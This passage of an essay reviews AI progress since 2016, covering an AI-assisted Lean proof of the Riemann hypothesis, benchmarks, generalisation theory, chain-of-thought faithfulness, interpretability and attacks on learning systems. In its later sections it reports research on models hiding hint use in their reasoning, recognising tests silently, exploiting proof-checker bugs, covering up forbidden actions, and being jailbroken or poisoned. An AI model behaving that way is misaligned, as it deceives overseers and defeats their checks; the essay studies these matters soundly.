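This comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. A child also learns by seeing, touching and being corrected, with a brain that evolution has already shaped. And no child learns 119 languages and several programming languages, as Qwen3 did. Warstadt and colleagues made a fairer comparison possible by running a contest to train the best model on 100 million words or fewer. On some tests of language, the winning design did better than models trained on trillions of words. So learning grammar may take far less data than companies use, and the rest of the data probably goes mostly towards knowledge and general skill. But people acquire general skill from little data too, and nobody has shown how to train a leading model that way.

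### Learning after release

Schank wanted a memory that every experience changes. As far as is publicly known, the main commercial models still lack one, because their weights don't change between releases. A model can use anything in its current conversation, and many products save notes that the model rereads later. This works well for facts, such as a customer's address or the reason an earlier attempt failed, but less well for skills, much as a person can't learn the violin just by reading notes about it.

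Updating the weights after every conversation would be the obvious solution, but it can damage what the model already knows. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old data with new, which is easier in an occasional large training run than in continual small ones. Fixed weights also help with safety, because a company can test a model before release and know that users will get the same one.

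A model with good notes and frequent replacements is still not what Schank asked for, because lasting learning happens only when the company trains a new version. Commercially, though, such a model may not need to learn by itself.

### Reasoning with checkable answers

In 2016 programs were bad at working through an unfamiliar problem in many steps. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, changed this. The model writes out its working for a problem several times and a program checks each final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. A simple version of the method then makes each right attempt more likely in proportion to 0.75, the amount by which it beat the average, and each wrong one less likely in proportion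 to 0.25, the amount by which it fell short.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning raised one model's score on a difficult American school mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%. Yue and colleagues doubted that such training teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), they gave models many attempts at each problem and found that the versions without this training eventually solved at least as many problems. On their account, the training makes a model more likely to find answers it could already reach by luck. But finding the right answer on the first attempt is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. Luck is also a poor explanation for what happened in November 2026.

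### The Riemann hypothesis

Garcia Moreno-Esteva had hoped for a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis and explain the proof. The first half of his wish has come true. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function equals zero only at certain predictable points and at points whose real part is exactly ½. This limits how far the primes can stray from a standard estimate. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and li(*x*) is the integral of 1/ln *t* from 0 to *x*, then Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the hypothesis implies

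|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / 8π, for *x* of at least 2,657.

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can miss by no more than about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Volunteers checked it within a day and announced their "full confidence" in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

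One risk was that the code correctly proved the wrong statement. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities then ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere. The checkers accepted the proof.

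Two of the checkers come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he had built one of them shortly before because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He had never seen a model try this unless someone asked it to.

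The proof may be too long for anyone to follow. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge released no written paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that much at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take about a year and a half. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

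Not all AI-assisted proofs are this hard to read. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results by how well people had understood them. The first was a readable proof that a fluid without friction can develop infinite speeds or forces in a finite time. The second proved the same for fluids with friction; its strategy was clear, but the write-up still needed work. Alpöge's proof ranked last. Tao described it as covering the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. It seemed to him, on a first look, to use the full power of the Langlands programme, a set of deep links between number theory and other areas of mathematics.

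Mathematicians have started to explain the proof. Plus' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reported that hundreds attended a talk on it by the number theorist Jack Thorne in a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the road to "rigorous human understanding" arduous. The institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, said the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

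Some critics think a result nobody understands should not count as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a milder view, common among mathematicians, that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding and lose value as a proxy when a machine can produce them without that understanding. He wants universities to reward good explanations as they have rewarded new proofs. This is a strong argument about what mathematicians should value but a weak one about what machines can do, since the theorem is true whether or not anyone finds the proof enlightening.

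Explanation is also needed for practical reasons. OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results in October 2026, and Huiberts (2026) complained in *This is normal bad work* that the company had neglected a basic duty to explain which steps were new and which were already known. Checking a proof by computer also may not verify the written version released with it. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's earlier result on fluids did not match the written argument. Alpöge avoided this problem only by releasing no written version.

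Another doubt concerns the machine's method. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador says it looks like the brute force that the computer Deep Blue used to beat the world chess champion in 1997. He adds that mathematicians have not yet found any new kind of mathematics in the proof, though he notes that he is not a mathematician and relied on automatic analysis. But brute force alone would not be enough, because with 30 possible moves at each step, a proof of only 20 steps has about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible routes. The system must have had some good way of judging which were worth trying. In March Tao had expected such a proof to depend on new mathematics, or on linking fields that nobody had linked before. In October he said that such a proof was still beyond AI.

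Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that people had for decades named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the sign of very advanced AI. This counts against the suspicion that AI companies simply pick famous problems that turn out to be easy for AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This is plausible because reinforcement learning needs a reliable test, but most work outside mathematics has no test as reliable as Lean.

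It also took months of repeated attempts in which Alpöge guided Claude, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Unfamiliar tasks and paid work

The 2016 Plan described carrying knowledge from one field to another as the obstacle to general AI. Large language models cover many fields because their training text does. This breadth makes generality hard to measure, because the training text may include something very like the test.

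François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to get around this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the original version in December 2024, within a set computing budget. It scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50% later that year. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the aim as well as the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1%.

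Sceptics take the drop in scores after each new version as a sign that models learn a type of puzzle rather than how to handle novelty. Others reply that the drops have not lasted. Both sides are probably right, because models do badly at first on an unfamiliar format and developers then quickly find ways to improve them. A launch score from March is therefore poor evidence of what models could do in December. Even so, the models improve with developers' help, whereas people can get used to a new game on their own.

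The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures something closer to ordinary work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files that the freelancer got, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

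A model that can produce both a floor plan and an animation is general in a way that no AI system was in 2016. The model still fell short of the freelancer on almost three projects in five. The index also excludes work that requires talking with a client or being part of a team, so 41.3% is not the share of all remote work that AI could take over. But the score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, and the projects are too varied for a trick that works on one kind of task to explain the rise.

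General models can even control robots, although they weren't designed mainly for that. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, chance could move the score by about ten percentage points either way. Small errors add up in physical tasks. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time. A simulation is also easier than a real kitchen, where floors are slippery and sensors get dirty. The 61 successes show that general knowledge carries over to movement, but a household robot that failed four times in ten would not be very useful.

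### Choosing what to investigate

Oezer and Golden both wanted machines that could decide what to ask or measure. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether they can. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or the expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

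The feedback available in each study probably explains much of the difference. In TasteVal, the model gets a bad result after a bad guess and can change course, whereas in TASTE it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. Judging untested ideas is also harder to train for, since it may take years to learn whether a proposal was good.

TasteVal measures success on tasks where progress shows up quickly, which may favour a model that is good at small improvements over a person with a better long-term idea. Still, much research consists of choosing the next experiment, and the comparison was with the best expert on each task, not the average one. TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, so a model could in principle lose marks for better judgement, though there is no sign of this in the scores. The scores are also less precise than they look, because 60% of 92 pairs is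 only about nine more than random guessing would get right on average.

Neither study fully answers Oezer's complaint that AI was poor at asking questions. Researchers supplied the tasks in TasteVal and the proposals in TASTE, and the question that Alpöge and Claude answered dates from 1859.

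## Do we understand why AI systems work and when they fail?

AI systems have improved much faster than anyone's understanding of them. Researchers can predict roughly how well a larger model will guess the next word, and they can often find the cause of a particular mistake by experiment. They still have no general theory of why deep learning works, and nobody can prove that a leading model will behave well. In Strategy 4 of the 2016 Plan, the National Science and Technology Council wanted assurance that AI systems would operate in a "well-understood manner" before they came into widespread use, but they are now widely used without that assurance.

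### Why large networks generalise

Classical statistics gives a good reason to distrust models with many adjustable numbers. Suppose ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A line has two adjustable numbers and misses most of the points slightly. A curve with ten can pass through every point, but only by bending to follow the noise. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it can leave the curve far from the true values between the points.

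Leaving out constants, a typical guarantee is that a model's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate in training by at most √(*d*/*n*). Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* measures the model's flexibility, which in a neural network grows with the number of weights. If *d* is 100 and *n* is 10,000, the difference is at most ten percentage points. Once *d* exceeds *n*, the limit is over 100% and the guarantee is worthless, though this does not prove that the model will fail.

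In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained a network of about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 small photographs, and it classified more than 85% of new photographs correctly. When they gave the training photographs random labels instead, the same network memorised all 50,000. The network was flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels, yet with real labels it learned something that carried over to new photographs.

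AI systems work partly because training favours some solutions over others. Suppose a model multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs of 1 and 1, and the right answer is 2. Weights of 1 and 1 fit this example perfectly, but so do 101 and −99. For new inputs of 1 and 0.9, the first pair gives 1.9 and the second gives 11.9. Training that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally, because the inputs are equal, and stops at 1 and 1. Researchers call this effect implicit regularisation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) treats it as a form of inductive bias, the assumptions that determine what a learner infers from its data.

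Implicit regularisation also helps to explain double descent. As engineers add weights to a network, its error on new cases first falls, then rises sharply around the point where the network has just enough weights to fit all its training data, then falls again. At the peak, the network may have only one way to fit the data, including the noise. Adding more weights creates many ways to fit the data, and training can settle on a smoother one. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) uses statistical physics to derive double descent from a phase transition in training, an abrupt change like water freezing.

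Two other theories are exact, but only in simplified settings. The training of an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights follows a fixed rule, the neural tangent kernel, that mathematicians can analyse fully. Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that a linear model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, if its inputs vary in a way that spreads the noise thinly over many directions that hardly affect new predictions. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) cautions that neither theory is complete, partly because real networks have finite width, which affects how they learn features of the data. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that traditional measures of complexity cannot fully explain generalisation. The 2016 task force's remark that the field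 had no unified theory is still true.

Large language models don't fit the original puzzle neatly. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion weights, but it trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 150 for each weight, so its ability to predict new text is less surprising. Researchers still need to explain why training a model to predict text also makes it good at so many other tasks.

### What scaling laws predict

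The most useful theory in practice is a set of formulas that engineers fitted to experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that the average error in predicting the next token was close to

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is the error that would remain however large the model, since nobody can predict text perfectly. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling both numbers takes about four times as much computing and reduces the error to 1.89. In terms of the −ln *p* measure of error, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.1%.

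A developer can use such a formula to forecast the result of an expensive training run from cheap ones, and to decide how to split a budget between model size and data. The constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and got noticeably different ones. The larger limitation is that the formula predicts only the average error. It doesn't explain why error falls in this way or predict which abilities a drop of 0.05 will bring, and it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning.

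### Written reasoning and real reasons

Winston and Sussman wanted machines to give a coherent account of their decisions that people could challenge. Today's reasoning models seem to offer one, because they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful if the information that determines the answer passes from the question through the written steps instead of bypassing them.

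Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints of six kinds. Some hints appealed to a user's opinion, and others put an answer in the question's metadata. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, so a faithful account would have mentioned it. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hint in 39.7% of its cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

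These percentages are inexact because they depend on how cases are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Using a keyword search, he also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. He took this as a sign that models suppress the information, but the gap could also arise because short answers omit most of the working.

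With only four options, a model may also choose the suggested answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) makes this less likely by using open-ended questions that the model has already answered correctly and adding hints that point to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that specific wrong answer, it has almost certainly used the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A doctor who hears a colleague's guess and then finds that the symptoms fit may truthfully give the symptoms as her reason. This is a good argument against calling an account false whenever it omits the hint, though the experiments behind it used models of at most eight billion weights. But someone who challenges a decision often wants to know about exactly that kind of omitted influence.

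*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tests models' written reasoning without having to judge what a model ought to mention. It compares cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The written reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with matching answers. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o changed its reasoning significantly when it changed its answer. A similarity score can miss a small change that reverses an argument, such as an added "not". But if an argument supports both answers equally well, it probably didn't determine which one the model gave.

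A model's written reasoning deserves more trust on hard problems than on easy ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that this reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

### Looking inside the network

Another way to test an explanation is to change the circumstances and see what happens. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that does this automatically for a dollar or two per investigation. In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain a program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and these names caused most of the errors. When the system renamed them "a" and "b",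 Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

This is close to the cross-examination that Winston and Sussman had in mind, but it finds causes in the prompt, not in the network. Interpretability researchers study the network's activations, the numbers that its units produce as they process an input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test but did not write this down. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, the team checked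 these findings by other means.

Karvonen and colleagues gave this tool and two others to an AI agent, but none helped it predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The autoencoder's text usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Similar tools had helped agents find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but that may be easier than explaining ordinary behaviour. The agent could only read activations, so the result is not evidence against methods that alter them.

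Some interpretability findings may not be real. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent brain activity. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many popular methods similarly produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against alternatives and report its uncertainty.

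Cammarata is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks it was a mistake to believe, as many researchers did, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron and can't be read until those concepts are untangled. He had helped to establish that view. In the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron signals he audited have one main function, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons. He calls his new view a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function. Even if he is right, a list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

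Two leading interpretability teams have stopped making a full explanation of models their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it would concentrate on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text was working well enough for Anthropic to use it in monitoring.

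Lindsey also gave urgent reasons for the change. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable guide to how models reached their answers, since Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve far more problems without writing out its steps than earlier Claude models could. The new tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The change is sensible for a company that has to release models safely now, but it leaves fewer people working on the 2016 question of why these systems work.

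### Attacks on learning systems

Vorobeychik had described two attacks to OSTP, evasion and poisoning. A toy spam filter shows how evasion works. The filter adds up the weights of the words it recognises and blocks any message that scores 4 or more. The weights are 3 for "prize", 2 for "free", 1 for "claim", −1 for "thanks" and −2 for "meeting". "Claim your free prize" scores 6, so the filter blocks it. The spammer can evade the filter by adding a few words. "Claim your free prize, and thanks for the meeting" scores 3 and reaches the inbox, although the offer is the same.

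A poisoning attacker changes the weights instead. If he adds enough messages about prizes, labeled "not spam", to the training data, the weight for "prize" might fall to 0.5. His original message would then score 3.5 and get through unchanged.

Similar arithmetic explains why tiny changes to a photograph can fool a classifier. If a classifier computes its score by adding up 150,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker can move the score by 6 by shifting each value by 0.004 in the right direction, a change too small for anyone to notice. Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave enough like one over small changes for this to work.

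Language models remain open to both kinds of attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and that developers can find them only by trial. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) broke most of 12 published defences by adapting the attack to each one, although many had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. On poisoning, Souly and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 13 billion weights and found that larger models did not need proportionally more bad documents to pick up a hidden weakness. Developers have made some attacks slower and more expensive, which helps, but a defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one.

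### What can engineers prove about a network?

Verification could in principle end this contest, because a proof covers every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of. The software carries ranges of values, instead of single values, through every layer of the network. If a pixel value may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and a unit doubles it and subtracts 0.5, the result lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the final range for "cat" lies above the range for "dog", no permitted change to the picture can make the system label a cat as a dog.

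Ranges don't record how values depend on one another. Suppose two units carry the same value, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything. The software can narrow them by treating each unit's on and off states as separate cases, but 30 units have more than a billion combinations.

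Small networks with exact requirements are the best candidates for proof. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, such as that they would not report the way clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each of these networks has about 13,000 weights and five inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems with networks ranging from 100 weights to 138 million. Teams could attempt problems of these sizes, but proofs do not always succeed.

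Transformers are harder to verify. The vision transformers in the competition had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, because their designers had made them shallow and narrow enough that the tools might be able to verify them. They classified only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The largest Qwen3 model has about three million times as many weights. Even a successful proof in this part of the competition would establish only that very slight changes to one picture cannot alter the network's answer, which could still be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

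Volunteers could check the Riemann proof within a day because a mathematical proof starts from an exact statement, and a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking twice as many steps takes roughly twice as long. There is no such list of steps showing that a language model will behave well, and nobody has an exact statement of good behaviour to prove. There are also too many possible inputs to test. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁵¹ different ten-token prompts.

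AI may still make verification more useful for the software around a model. A post on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models are making it feasible to verify ordinary software at a much larger scale. That would help engineers build something like Beltran's small, fixed kernel, which can block a forbidden action without anyone understanding why the model attempted it. For everything else, companies depend on testing and monitoring. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

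### Has brain science guided AI?

The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines expected that understanding biological intelligence would lead to better machines. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, was already funding Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a project with a similar aim. IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, co-chaired the task force that wrote the 2016 Plan.

The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. It then used electron microscopy to map the same cubic millimetre of brain, which spanned several visual areas and contained more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick had given such a map as an example of something impossible (The New York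 Times, 2025).

Using the map, Ding and colleagues reported in a companion paper that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to one another, even across different areas. David Markowitz, who used to manage the programme at IARPA, told Neuroscience News that the work was the first platform for studying structure and function at the scale needed to understand intelligence. But the map is only a starting point. It doesn't explain how a mouse sees, it covers less than one per cent of the mouse's brain, and people have proofread only some of its neurons.

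Brain science influenced earlier AI research. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and studies of the visual cortex inspired an important design for image recognition. But the transformer and the methods that now train it to reason did not come from a map of the brain. Since 2016, AI has arguably done more for brain science than brain science has done for AI. According to MICrONS Explorer, the project's website, the team needed both AI and human proofreaders to reconstruct the mouse's neurons from the microscope images.
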